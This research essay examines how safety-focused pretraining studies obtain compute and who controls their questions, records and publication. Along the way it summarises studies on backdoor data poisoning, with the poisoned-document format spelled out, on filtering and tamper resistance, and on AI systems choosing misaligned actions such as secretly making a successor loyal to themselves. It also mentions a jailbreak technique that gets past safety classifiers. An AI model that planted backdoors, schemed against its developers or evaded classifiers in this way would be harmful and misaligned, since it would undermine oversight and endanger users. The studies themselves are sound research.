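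The researchers trained on what they call an industry cluster of Nvidia A100s, without naming its owner. Five of the eight researchers list Meta as an affiliation, so Meta is the most likely owner. The team estimates its total computation at about 1.75 × 10²³ FLOP, while the FLOP rule gives 6.1 × 10²² for the 35 runs. The processors ran at roughly 35 per cent of their peak speed, and dividing 6.1 × 10²² by 0.35 gives almost exactly the published total, so that total probably counts what the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. OLMo's openness saved the team a lot of engineering, but it did not reduce the compute needed for these runs.

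The rule favours a new run here, since the planted documents appeared at random points throughout training. But the team had enough compute for only 5 per cent of the original OLMo training length, and its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51 per cent on eight standard tests, compared with 63 per cent for the original. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. Poisoning a late OLMo checkpoint would have given them a more capable model with a less realistic training history, which might have been better for studying that behaviour.

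In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether removing toxic text from pretraining data makes a model harder to control later. The four Harvard researchers trained new models with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo design. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive language, as 0 to 25 per cent of the data. They trained two models, with different seeds, on each of the six resulting mixtures, which ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

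The models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text by default. They also represented toxicity more distinctly in their internal signals, and Li and colleagues could suppress it more effectively by steering the models, which meant shifting those signals during generation. Up to a point, steered models trained on more 4chan text were less toxic. The amount of clean text stayed constant, so the model with the most 4chan text trained on 28 per cent more tokens than the one with none, and the extra training might explain part of the improvement.

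This study needed at least one model trained on almost no toxic text, so an ordinary web-trained checkpoint would not have worked. Each run took under 12 hours on 16 H100s, so all twelve used less than 2,304 GPU-hours, or about $4,600 at the assumed rental rate. At that price, a group that can rent a small cluster for a week has little reason to accept the compromises of continuing from an existing checkpoint. It is unclear who owned the GPUs.

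Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, combined a released model with a new run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, from its original starting weights on 210 billion tokens. They kept the original batches and their order but changed 1.8 per cent of the tokens to carry out ten unrelated experiments at once. One experiment successfully repeated the poisoning from the earlier study, and the model leaked much more of a private prompt when the trigger was present.

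Bordt and Pawelczyk, at the universities of Tübingen and Vienna, ran ten experiments by training one modified model. Ai2 had already trained the same model on the same batches without the changes, so for their control they took its checkpoint from step 90,000 and trained only the last 10,000 steps, a tenth of a full run. The modified model took 15 days on one machine with eight H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour. The researchers say this was just within their compute budget, but don't say who owned the machine.

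Running ten experiments together is sound only if they don't affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested this with short continuations from an OLMo checkpoint, adding the data for one experiment at a time and measuring its effect on the others. They found no significant interference. The method did not suit one of the ten, which tests whether a model can complete passages word for word without having read them in that form. The finished model scored 55.15 per cent on questions the experiments did not target, compared with 55.51 for the control, so the changes did little harm to general performance.

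Safety groups could share a run this way, as long as each changes only a small part of the data. Filtering out a whole subject might be too large a change, since it could alter the other experiments' results. Bordt and Pawelczyk have also released software for continuing OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 models.

### Starting from the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues released the finished models, the complete unfiltered training data and the random initial weights. EleutherAI's model card lists 18 models, with 101 checkpoints for those from the pretraining stage and 11 for those from annealing. According to the card, the original optimizer states are still being uploaded, so anyone planning an exact continuation should check for them first.

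The model card also gives the scores that the paper omits for the most selective filter. The model trained with that filter scored 38.0 per cent on the multiple-choice biology questions and 29.4 per cent with the options hidden. On the hidden-options test, the filter achieved nearly 60 per cent of the strictest filter's reduction in score while discarding about a ninth as much pretraining text. A developer who cares about lost data might accept that trade-off, although a single training run is weak evidence for it.

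These checkpoints reduce the number of new runs that other researchers need. Someone who wants to know how much biology text would restore the missing knowledge can continue training a filtered checkpoint on that text. The experiment requires a model trained without the subject, and EleutherAI has already paid for one. At the assumed rental price, the annealing stage costs about $2,800, compared with $31,000 for a full run. A group interested in chemistry or cybersecurity still has to train a model from scratch, because the filters removed only biology.

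Testing how well the finished models resist attack requires no further pretraining. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked an unfiltered and a filtered model from the release, and dispute that information removal alone explains the measured difference in tamper resistance. Their attacks used far fewer updates than the original ones, so the results don't settle how the models compare under long fine-tuning, but they do put the study's central claim in doubt. Because the weights were public, a group without a pretraining budget could run these tests.

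### Where the rule breaks down

Some methods need a new run even though the model is trained on the data in question. *DETER* (2026) suppresses a subject during pretraining by changing the weights to make text about it less probable. At every model size in the study, this more than doubled the measured tamper resistance compared with filtering alone or with unlearning after pretraining. Because the model is trained on text about the subject many times, a researcher who asked only whether it should have seen the data would wrongly continue from an existing checkpoint. It is better to ask when the intervention has to begin.

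The effect of data added late in training can also depend on the data the model was trained on earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined how text about AI affects the behaviour of models with 6.9 billion parameters. During midtraining, the researchers added invented documents that show AI systems behaving well, both to ordinary models and to models whose pretraining data contained no discussion of AI. The filtered models were misaligned slightly less often. Continuing an ordinary checkpoint would have given nearly the same result in this case, but the researchers needed both kinds of model to find that out.

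It is hard to say whether a checkpoint can replace a new run for studying poisoning, because an attacker can't choose when the model reads the planted text. Some of it will arrive early in training and some late, so continuing from a checkpoint reproduces only part of the attack. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, both the continued and the new runs showed that the number of poisoned examples matters most, so continuation is a good way to choose among designs before starting a full run. But the number needed differed. The Pythia backdoor took thousands of examples when they filled whole batches, while the backdoor in the sweep of new runs took at most 250 spread over an entire run. The two experiments also used different behaviours and schedules, so it isn't yet clear how much of the gap comes from starting halfway.

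## Public supercomputers, grants and donated cloud time

A group that needs a new training run but has no company to do it must find compute elsewhere. In Britain and the United States, safety researchers have pretrained models on public supercomputers and on computing time that companies donated. The British government also offers safety research grants that can include compute.

### Isambard-AI and Baskerville

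The University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI, the largest of the Isambard machines and part of the AI Research Resource, the UK government's pool of computers for AI research. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used it for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* and credit the machine's funding to the government, through UK Research and Innovation, and to the Science and Technology Facilities Council.

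The national cluster has about 5,000 GH200 chips, according to Geodesic Research, a Cambridge nonprofit with access to it. Each GH200 joins a CPU to a GPU of the same generation as the H100. One of EleutherAI's filtered 7B runs took 15,632 H100-hours, so the whole cluster could in principle do the same work in little more than three hours, though no safety group gets all of it.

Geodesic Research describes Isambard as supporting research organisations based in the UK. A nonprofit can therefore get time on it without being a university, but an American group such as EleutherAI probably needs a British partner. Researchers can apply to UK Research and Innovation for time on the AI Research Resource. The AI Security Institute has its own priority access and supplies compute to at least one outside group, Geodesic.

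Baskerville is a smaller cluster at the University of Birmingham, built around Nvidia A100s with research council money. An A100's advertised peak speed is about a third of an H100's, so at the same efficiency a filtered run would take roughly 50,000 A100-hours. The machine was much better suited to the poisoning study's Pythia experiments, because each resumed training a half-trained model for only a few hundred batches.

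### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) and control (limiting the harm from systems that don't). Irving (2025), the institute's chief scientist and an adviser on the filtering study, announced more than £15 million for the project and named other governments, industry, venture capital firms and philanthropists as partners. The partners at launch included Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

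The launch terms allowed grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon promised up to £5 million in cloud credits across the programme. A £1 million grant (about $1.3 million) spent entirely on compute would pay for around 40 filtered runs at $2 per GPU-hour, or 11 at the price implied by EleutherAI's $476,000 contract. The largest grants could therefore fund a serious pretraining study, but the smaller ones might not cover one full run and the staff to do it.

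It is unclear whether any award has paid for pretraining. Much alignment research is theoretical or uses models that are already trained, so a programme of this kind could spend all its money well without funding any pretraining.

### NAIRR and the Hubble models

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the American counterpart to the British programme. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started it as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers at American institutions can apply for time on federally funded computers and on machines that companies contribute. The award NSF and Nvidia made to Ai2 for a single project is separate from NAIRR.

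*Hubble* (2025) used computing time that its researchers, most of them at the University of Southern California, got from Nvidia through NAIRR. It studied memorisation, a model's tendency to repeat passages of its training text word for word. Memorisation matters for privacy and copyright, and it can let a model score well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

The team trained models with about 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each of the four combinations, it trained one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with planted passages, such as book extracts, biographies and test questions.

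| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1.2 billion | 500 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| 8.3 billion | 100 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ |
| 8.3 billion | 500 billion | 2.5 × 10²² |

Training the eight models took about 6.9 × 10²² FLOP in total. On H100s at the speed assumed earlier, that is around 48,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $95,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. By the same FLOP rule, the largest Hubble models took slightly more computation than EleutherAI's filtered models.

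When a passage was planted a fixed number of times, the models trained on 100 billion tokens memorised it better than those trained on 500 billion. Memorisation therefore depends on the passage's share of the training data, whereas Souly and colleagues found that backdoors depend on the number of documents containing the trigger. The two studies measure different things, and recalling one exact passage among billions may be more fragile than responding to a trigger repeated in hundreds of documents. The Hubble team trained six more models with the passages planted at different stages of training, and found that a model can forget a passage it stops encountering.

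The longer runs greatly improved the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent. *Hubble* reports that the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.0 per cent after 100 billion tokens and 53.9 after 500 billion. An applicant who cuts the training text to fit a small allocation may therefore end up with a model that has learned too little for the planned test to measure anything. That would undermine a study of whether filtering removes knowledge, though a study of word-for-word recall could still work.

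### Geodesic Research and an allocation worth $500,000

Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and pretraining for EleutherAI's study and then joined Geodesic, which Puria Radmard and Cameron Tice had founded in July 2025, a month before the filtering paper came out. In his profile on a discussion forum, O'Brien describes Geodesic as "a new lab focused on compute-intensive safety research". Geodesic offered a way to keep using pretraining experience that would have been dispersed after a single-paper partnership.

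In a donation request on Manifund, a charitable fundraising site, Geodesic Research reported having about $500,000 worth of H100 time from the AI Security Institute for the first quarter of 2026. None of the other British projects described here has published the size of its allocation. Geodesic does not give the number of hours or the price behind its valuation, so the table shows three possibilities, using EleutherAI's figure of 15,632 GPU-hours for a filtered 7B run.

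| Price per GPU-hour | Source of the price | GPU-hours for $500,000 | Filtered 7B runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Rent assumed earlier | 250,000 | About 16 |
| $4.00 | H100 price used by Maiwald and colleagues | 125,000 | About 8 |
| $7.30 | Implied by EleutherAI's contract | 68,500 | About 4 |

The last price probably overvalues the hours, because EleutherAI's contract seems to have covered more than finished runs. But a new team would also lose time to tests and crashes, so it could reasonably expect four to eight finished runs, which is enough for a study on the scale of EleutherAI's.

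A group also has to use the time within one quarter, which a three-person team can easily fail to do. Using 250,000 GPU-hours in 90 days requires keeping about 116 GPUs busy day and night, with the data ready at the start.

Geodesic Research wrote in its funding request that "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck." It asked for $450,000 for six months, of which about $330,000 was for its three researchers' salaries and $120,000 for someone to handle hiring and contracts. In the previous 12 months, the group and its founders had received $210,000 in cash from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and $124,660 from the AI Security Institute. The compute was worth more than the two grants combined, but Geodesic couldn't use it to pay anyone.

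In the request, Geodesic also claims to be the only organisation outside the leading companies positioned to do pretraining safety research openly and at scale. Ai2 and EleutherAI are obvious exceptions, though Geodesic had reason to overlook them because it was asking for money. In its later announcement, it calls itself "one of the few" nonprofits in that position, which is easier to defend.

### Training on stories about AI

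In *Alignment Pretraining*, Geodesic's first pretraining study, Tice, Radmard, O'Brien and their co-authors tested whether training on text about AI changes how a model behaves when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. The web contains many stories and essays about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them might imitate those systems. The study's models were the same size as EleutherAI's filtered ones and were trained on about as much text.

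They compared four models. For the baseline, they took the unfiltered checkpoint from EleutherAI's study and did only the midtraining themselves. For the second, they removed almost all discussion of AI with a blocklist that flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to make up the difference. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

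The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The invented documents covered situations from the articles, but the team kept the textbook scenarios out of them.

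| Model | Misaligned choices, article questions (%) | Misaligned choices, textbook questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 40 |
| AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents on bad behaviour | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents on good behaviour | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing the discussion. The effect carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. The documents about bad behaviour had only a small effect on the article questions and none on the textbook ones.

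The advantage from training on documents about good behaviour persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fine-tuned baseline still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on those documents. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also chose the misaligned action less often than the baseline after post-training, although it had done so more often on the earlier article questions. Adding the documents about good behaviour lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

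Choosing between two written options is a weak test of how an AI system would act with real tools and a long task. The invented documents often describe an AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, a format close to that of the questions, so a model could learn to recognise the respectable option without becoming more reliable. The researchers acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic tests, and say they chose to train several weak models rather than fewer, more capable ones.

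They also lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other seeds. Chance probably does not explain the fall from 45 to 9 per cent, but it could explain some of the rise from 45 to 51 per cent.

Each full run used about 20,000 H100-hours, somewhat more than EleutherAI's. The three new models took around 60,000 GPU-hours, or $120,000 at the assumed rental rate, and reusing EleutherAI's checkpoint saved another 18,000 GPU-hours. The team thanks Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference for machines, and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for access to Isambard. It also credits EleutherAI, Ai2 and other open developers for the training software and prepared web text, which a small group would have struggled to produce itself.

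### Why Geodesic stopped doing full runs

The same study gave Geodesic a reason to move away from pretraining. The researchers continued training a model that had finished midtraining on 1 billion more tokens, half of them from the documents about good behaviour. After fine-tuning, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on such documents throughout. At the study's rate of 20,000 GPU-hours for 550 billion tokens, the extra billion took about 36 GPU-hours, or $73 of rented time.

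Geodesic Research now says it is "moving away from full pretraining runs". It cites this result and advice from the leading companies that they can adopt a change to midtraining more easily than one that requires a new model. Most of its work uses Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. By the FLOP rule, training it takes less than twice as much computation per token as training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, although storing and moving all the weights adds overhead. The model can carry out long tasks, so the researchers can test much more than two-way choices.

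A job listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board still describes Geodesic's work as "pre- and post-training of models at the 120B scale". Given Geodesic's own account, the pre-training mentioned there is probably midtraining, since pretraining a competitive model of that size from scratch would need far more compute than the group has reported.

The change works for studying the effects of adding good examples, but not of removing data, because Nvidia has already chosen Nemotron's training data. One of the few independent teams with experience of 7B runs has therefore moved to work that doesn't require such runs.

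Geodesic expects a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to pay for compute alongside the AI Security Institute's contribution. The grant had not been finalized when Geodesic announced it. The group also plans to acquire a second cluster.

Groups that rent this much compute have to decide things that a public allocation settles for its users. During the group's negotiations, O'Brien wondered whether a contract with a European data centre carried more risk than one with an American centre, and whether outside groups should pay for formal security certification. He was concerned that such choices might later affect access to companies' private models. He also reported that the safeguards on Claude Fable, an Anthropic model his team uses for engineering, had begun to flag work on making GPU clusters faster. He did not yet know how much this would slow the research. A faster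 cluster can do more work within the same allocation, so a company's rules can limit the research of even a group with its own machines.

### Filtering at several scales

EleutherAI's filtering study left open how the effect of filtering changes with model size. In early 2026, O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic wanted to study this but lacked the compute, and hoped to do it that year, perhaps in the second half. By November 2026, neither group appeared to have published such a study. Others had answered parts of the question, mostly with much smaller machines.

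| Study | Type and size of model | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | Language, 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters | 2 or 8 H200s |
| *DETER* | Language, 113 million to 1.03 billion | 1 to 5 GPUs, depending on size |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 8 million to 3 billion | Isambard-AI |

For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford University, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, removed medical text from the training data. They chose medicine because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They calculated how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting training compute about 30-fold, and removing individual tokens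 was equivalent to cutting it 7,000-fold. Both figures grew with model size.

These runs were cheap. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 1.8-billion-parameter model takes about 270 H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier, or $540. It is unclear who owned the H200s, but many university groups could have paid for a few such models.

Knowledge filtered out of a model's training data may be easy to restore with further training. Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi, of the Swiss university EPFL, trained filtered models at four sizes as a baseline for the method in *DETER*. They measured how many tokens of medical research an attacker would need to bring each model level with an unfiltered one. The smallest model needed about 130,000 tokens and the largest about 100,000, even though the largest had about nine times as many parameters and nine times as much training text. Each token takes more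 computation in a larger model, so the computation for the attack rose about sevenfold. Pretraining computation rose more than eightyfold, so filtering became easier to undo relative to the computation used to build the model.

Maiwald and colleagues found a different pattern in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as ordinary language models learn from text. The team, which included researchers from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, removed viral proteins from the training data and tested, among other things, how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Between the smallest size and the largest, the unfiltered model's rank correlation with laboratory results for viral proteins rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071 for a filtered model. For other proteins, the two improved equally.

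Most of the measured harm to performance came from a single family of viruses, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on many other families. The team trained each model with only one seed and for fewer steps than the original version of the architecture, citing the expense of pretraining.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but was at most $79 of H100 time at 3 billion parameters. By the FLOP rule, that is less than half a per cent of the computation used to pretrain the model. Maiwald and colleagues also interpreted the reported 17 hours on two H200s as covering four attacks on EleutherAI's models, which would put the cost of a single attack that trains all the weights at about $50.

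Maiwald and colleagues' larger models needed a larger share of the pretraining text to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that the share fell as models grew. The study designs may explain some of this difference. Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so a fixed number of fine-tuning tokens would be a smaller share of it. Protein sequences may also behave differently from medical writing.

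According to Maiwald and colleagues, another 2026 study, by Roland and colleagues, found that filtering has a greater effect on larger language models, in a range from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. That range comes close to the size of EleutherAI's models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed the question as unsettled in August. Larger models learn more from each example, so the few relevant documents that a filter misses could affect them more.

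An estimate based on EleutherAI's design shows what is within reach of an applicant. Suppose a group trained one filtered and one unfiltered model at a quarter, half and double the size of the existing ones, with text in proportion. Compute grows with the square of model size, so the six models would take:

2 × (1/16 + 1/4 + 4) × 15,632 ≈ 135,000 GPU-hours

EleutherAI has already released the middle pair. The total is slightly more than Geodesic's $500,000 allocation would cover at $4 per GPU-hour, and a little over half of what it would cover at $2. Geodesic evidently had other plans for that time and too few people to run a second large project.

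The two largest models account for 93 per cent of the estimate. Without them, the study would take under 10,000 GPU-hours, or about $20,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, which a modest grant could cover. But the smaller models would probably know too little biology for the test to detect a loss. EleutherAI's unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model scored only 36 per cent with the answer options hidden, where guessing scores 25, and filtering could lower the score of a model a quarter of its size even less. A cheap version of the study would have to measure how well the models predict biological text, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine, and would not show how much dangerous knowledge a large filtered model retains.

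## Who controls the question, the records and the release

A group that borrows or rents its machines can still do independent research. How independent it is depends on what else the supplier controls. A group may hold any of these five powers without holding the others:

- choosing the question
- running the experiment
- seeing the raw records, such as the exact data, the training logs and the checkpoints
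- deciding what to publish and when
- repeating the work without the partner

*Let's have more partial insiders* divides access in a similar way. The essay is about people who work with AI companies without being employed by them. Such a person might see a model's weights but not its training data, or the final weights but not earlier checkpoints, so the labels "insider" and "outsider" hide what that person can see.

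The table shows whether the group at the top of each column could use each power without the consent of whoever supplied its machines or money. "Unclear" means that no known public statement addresses the point.

| Power | EleutherAI | UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute | Ai2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Yes: Biderman had the idea | Partly: their researchers had the hypothesis, but Anthropic's ran the main test | Partly: its largest award has a set purpose |
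| Running the experiment | Yes, on a rented cluster | Only the smaller experiments | Yes, on clusters that a contractor manages |
| Seeing the raw records | Yes | Unclear for the 72 models | Yes |
| Deciding what to publish | Unclear: the payer is unknown | Unclear | Apparently yes, but the award's terms are unclear |
| Repeating the work | Yes, at about $31,000 a run | Partly: some training settings are missing | Yes, at about $430,000 for the 7B model |

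Outsiders know least about who controls publication. Author lists and acknowledgements show who did the work, but rarely who could have blocked its release. Both joint studies were published, so nobody blocked them entirely. A partner may still have had the right to read a draft first or to ask for a number to be removed, and readers couldn't tell from the finished paper whether a partner had used that right.

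The raw records matter most for the 72-model sweep. The paper's charts show the average and range of each measurement over three seeds. If the two institutes received only those measurements from Anthropic, they could not have noticed a mistake in preparing the data, such as software duplicating or dropping planted documents. It is unclear from the paper what they received, but they may well have seen everything, since two of the AI Security Institute's researchers led the project.

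Counting names doesn't settle who controlled the study either. Souly and colleagues list four core contributors and four senior advisers, and three in each group belong to the public institutes. Javier Rando, the only core contributor at Anthropic, also lists an affiliation with the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The public institutes therefore had most of the people in these roles, but Anthropic ran the models that make the study hard to repeat.

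The two joint studies had different partners but also shared contributors. Xander Davies, Yarin Gal and Robert Kirk, all of the AI Security Institute, co-wrote both. O'Brien and colleagues thank Alexandra Souly, who led the poisoning study's experiments with Pythia checkpoints, for advice on the filtering study's methods. If the institute's staff favour certain questions or share a blind spot, that could affect both papers. The studies' success is therefore weaker evidence for partnerships in general than the success of two unrelated projects would be.

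### What each team released

O'Brien and colleagues published their models, their filtering and evaluation code, and the training text for the unfiltered baseline. They could be this open because the filter targets a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

With the text and the filter, an outsider can work out which documents the team removed. An outsider who had to rebuild the blocklist or retrain the classifier would get a slightly different set, but one close enough for most purposes. A separate file of the removed documents would therefore reveal little new, but it would save both replicators and attackers some work. The blocklist alone flagged about 35 million of the 410 million pretraining documents, many of them irrelevant. The most selective version of the filter flagged only about 4 million, and a much larger share of those are probably about the sensitive subject.

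O'Brien and colleagues hope that tamper resistance will be enough against attackers who are short of data, but their argument is weaker because a filter that finds documents to remove can also find them for an attacker. That does little harm when the filter targets only a proxy for dangerous text. A developer filtering truly dangerous text would have good reason to keep the blocklist and classifier secret, so the openness of this study may not carry over to the filters that matter most. Outsiders could then no longer check how well those filters worked.

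A full replication also needs material that EleutherAI doesn't control. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers must apply to WMDP's creators for access to the sensitive papers, which the team used both to build the filter and to attack the models. The precaution is reasonable, but it gives another party a say in who can repeat the experiment.

The poisoning study is much less open. There appears to be no public copy of the 72 models, their checkpoints or the training code. The risk of helping attackers is a weak reason to withhold the planted documents, because a programmer could reproduce them in minutes from the description Souly and colleagues give. Each document consists of an excerpt from a public document, then the trigger, then a few hundred tokens drawn at random from a published vocabulary.

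The same reason is hardly stronger for withholding the models. They write nonsense after a trigger phrase, and even the largest trained on only 260 billion tokens, far fewer than the open models people use. Someone who downloaded one would gain no dangerous ability. The training code and settings are more commercially sensitive because competitors might learn from them how Anthropic trains its models. If that was the concern, the partners could have released the weights without the code.

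Withholding the models makes follow-up work much more expensive. Souly and colleagues left open whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. With a public copy of a poisoned 13-billion-parameter model, another group could test this by fine-tuning it. On 300 million tokens, the amount EleutherAI's team used in its attacks, the computation would be:

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

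At the H100 speed assumed earlier, that takes about 16 GPU-hours, or $33 at $2 per GPU-hour. Without the model, the group first has to pretrain one, which takes about 14,000 GPU-hours, or $28,000. The same models would be useful for research on detecting backdoors, since they come in four sizes and someone knows exactly what is hidden in each.

This difference affected later research. Within a year of the filtering study, Rosati and colleagues attacked its models and questioned its explanation of tamper resistance, and Geodesic used its unfiltered checkpoint as a baseline. Researchers who followed up the poisoning study had to train their own models, at smaller scales and with other behaviours, so their results can't directly confirm or refute those of the original sweep.

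### Anthropic's own filtering study

Anthropic also published a study of pretraining filters in 2025, shortly after EleutherAI's. It used different methods but reached the same broad conclusion, that developers can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data without much damage to a model's other abilities. Because separate teams did the work, the two studies together are better evidence than either alone.

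Outsiders can check more of EleutherAI's study than of Anthropic's. They can download EleutherAI's models and rerun the tests, try a stronger attack, or read the documents that the filter would reject. They can examine the reasoning and reported numbers in Anthropic's study, but there appears to be no public copy of the models or their training data. Any error that the company's own researchers missed will probably stay in the results.

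Companies' evidence on filtering is mixed, and OpenAI has reported negative results. The disagreement could come from the subject, the strictness of the filter, the size of the models or the way researchers tested them, but outsiders can't test these explanations without the models and data. EleutherAI complained in its August 2025 post that companies claiming to filter their data for safety did not describe their methods, how much they removed or what effect it had. Anthropic's study partly answers that complaint by reporting the effect on models trained for the purpose.

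Customers can't learn from it what Anthropic does with its own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes the training data as a proprietary mix and mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". That description could cover anything from removing spam to removing virology texts.

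A company has the advantage of being able to test a filter on its own best data and, if it chooses, on models far more capable than EleutherAI's budget allowed. If outside researchers could inspect such a test, under confidentiality if necessary, it would combine the scale of a company's study with some of the scrutiny that EleutherAI's allows. The partners in the poisoning study were well placed to arrange something like this, which is another reason to want to know what records the institutes saw.

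### Whether supplied compute biases the results

A company can bias the research it supports without falsifying anything. It can supply machines for some proposals and turn down others. Researchers who hope for more computing time may avoid subjects that would embarrass the company. If a project produces an unwelcome result, the partners may lose interest in writing it up.

The best test would compare many studies of the same question, some done with company compute and some without, but pretraining safety research has too few studies for that. Only a handful of teams outside the leading companies have trained models from scratch for safety studies, and several of them share staff, software or funders. No known study measures how donated compute affects safety findings, so the charge can only be judged from particular cases, which are easy to cherry-pick.

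Bias seems most likely in the choice of questions, and it is hardest to detect there because nobody publishes a list of refused proposals. The poisoning study is weak evidence against such bias. Anthropic helped to show that models like its own are easier to poison than people had thought, but it risked little by agreeing to the study. The result applies to every developer that trains on web text, and the study used a harmless backdoor in models built for the experiment. Anthropic could also argue, as it did, that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. Supplying the compute for outsiders to look for a planted behaviour in Claude itself would be a much harder test of the company's willingness.

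Companies also influence the choice of questions without supplying anything. Geodesic moved away from full pretraining runs partly because leading companies said they could adopt changes to midtraining more easily. This influence isn't improper, since a safety method only helps if developers use it, but it steers independent groups towards methods that fit the companies' existing plans and away from those that would require a new model.

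The AI Security Institute published a technique called boundary-point jailbreaking that can defeat Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that screen requests for dangerous content. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), the technique can discover universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past the classifiers on a wide range of requests. Its publication suggests that cooperation does not always keep critics quiet, since a partner that feared losing Anthropic's goodwill would have had reason to withhold it.

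But the institute is backed by a government, and Anthropic benefits from tests by an official body. A small nonprofit has less to bargain with. While weighing up data centre contracts and security certification, O'Brien also asked how groups like his can be seen as trustworthy. A group that wants to be trusted with a company's private models has a reason to be polite about the company, though O'Brien wasn't writing about holding back criticism.

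The filtering study reports unwelcome results well. O'Brien and colleagues say in the abstract that the filter's main weakness is that it doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt, and they label their false-biology experiment a negative result in the table of contents. They left out some scores, but anyone can check them because EleutherAI released the model. A policy of releasing models makes it harder for authors to hide a result, whatever their reasons for omitting it.

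Souly and colleagues also report results that complicate their main finding, such as the failure with 100 documents. This suggests they were careful, but the partners could still have run an experiment that they never mentioned.

Defenders of such partnerships can point to the statements of contributions, which show that neither study simply put outside names on a company's work. But these statements describe only who did the work, and a veto belongs to whoever signed the agreements, who may not be an author.

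Using several sources of compute gives a project more protection if no single one is essential. CoreWeave could have withdrawn its donated GPUs while EleutherAI was developing the filters, but it could not control the later stages, and the team attacked the finished models on a public machine. But without the $476,000 contract there would have been no models to attack, so whoever paid for it had more power over the project than any other supplier.

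The public partners' strongest safeguard in the poisoning study was their own set of Pythia experiments, which supported the hypothesis without using any of Anthropic's machines. If the sweep had gone badly for Anthropic and the company had refused to publish it, the institutes could still have published the Pythia results, and other researchers could have checked them against EleutherAI's public checkpoints. A smaller experiment that doesn't depend on the partner gives a research group evidence it can use if the partner withholds results, and it can be very cheap.

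Each partner was also free to interpret the results in its own way. EleutherAI's post on the filtering study opens with a disclaimer that the views in it aren't necessarily those of the institutions it worked with. Anthropic and the Turing researchers publicly drew different conclusions about how worrying 250 poisoned documents are. Readers learn more from two accounts that disagree than from one agreed statement, although the freedom to interpret a result matters less than the freedom to publish it.

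### The government as an interested party

Publicly funded research isn't neutral, because the funding reflects government priorities. Ministers decided that the AI Security Institute would not focus on bias, so a group that wanted to study how filtering affects a model's political bias would have to look for another partner. The National Science Foundation's award to Ai2 supports the American government's aim of leading in open models.

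The institute also depends on companies, because it needs early access to test their models. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 includes the institute's tests of the models' cyber abilities, the strength of their safeguards, their behaviour, and how well people can monitor their reasoning. A quarrel over a joint paper could put that early access at risk as well as the paper. Anthropic depends on the institute in turn, because it can cite the tests as outside evidence that it takes safety seriously.

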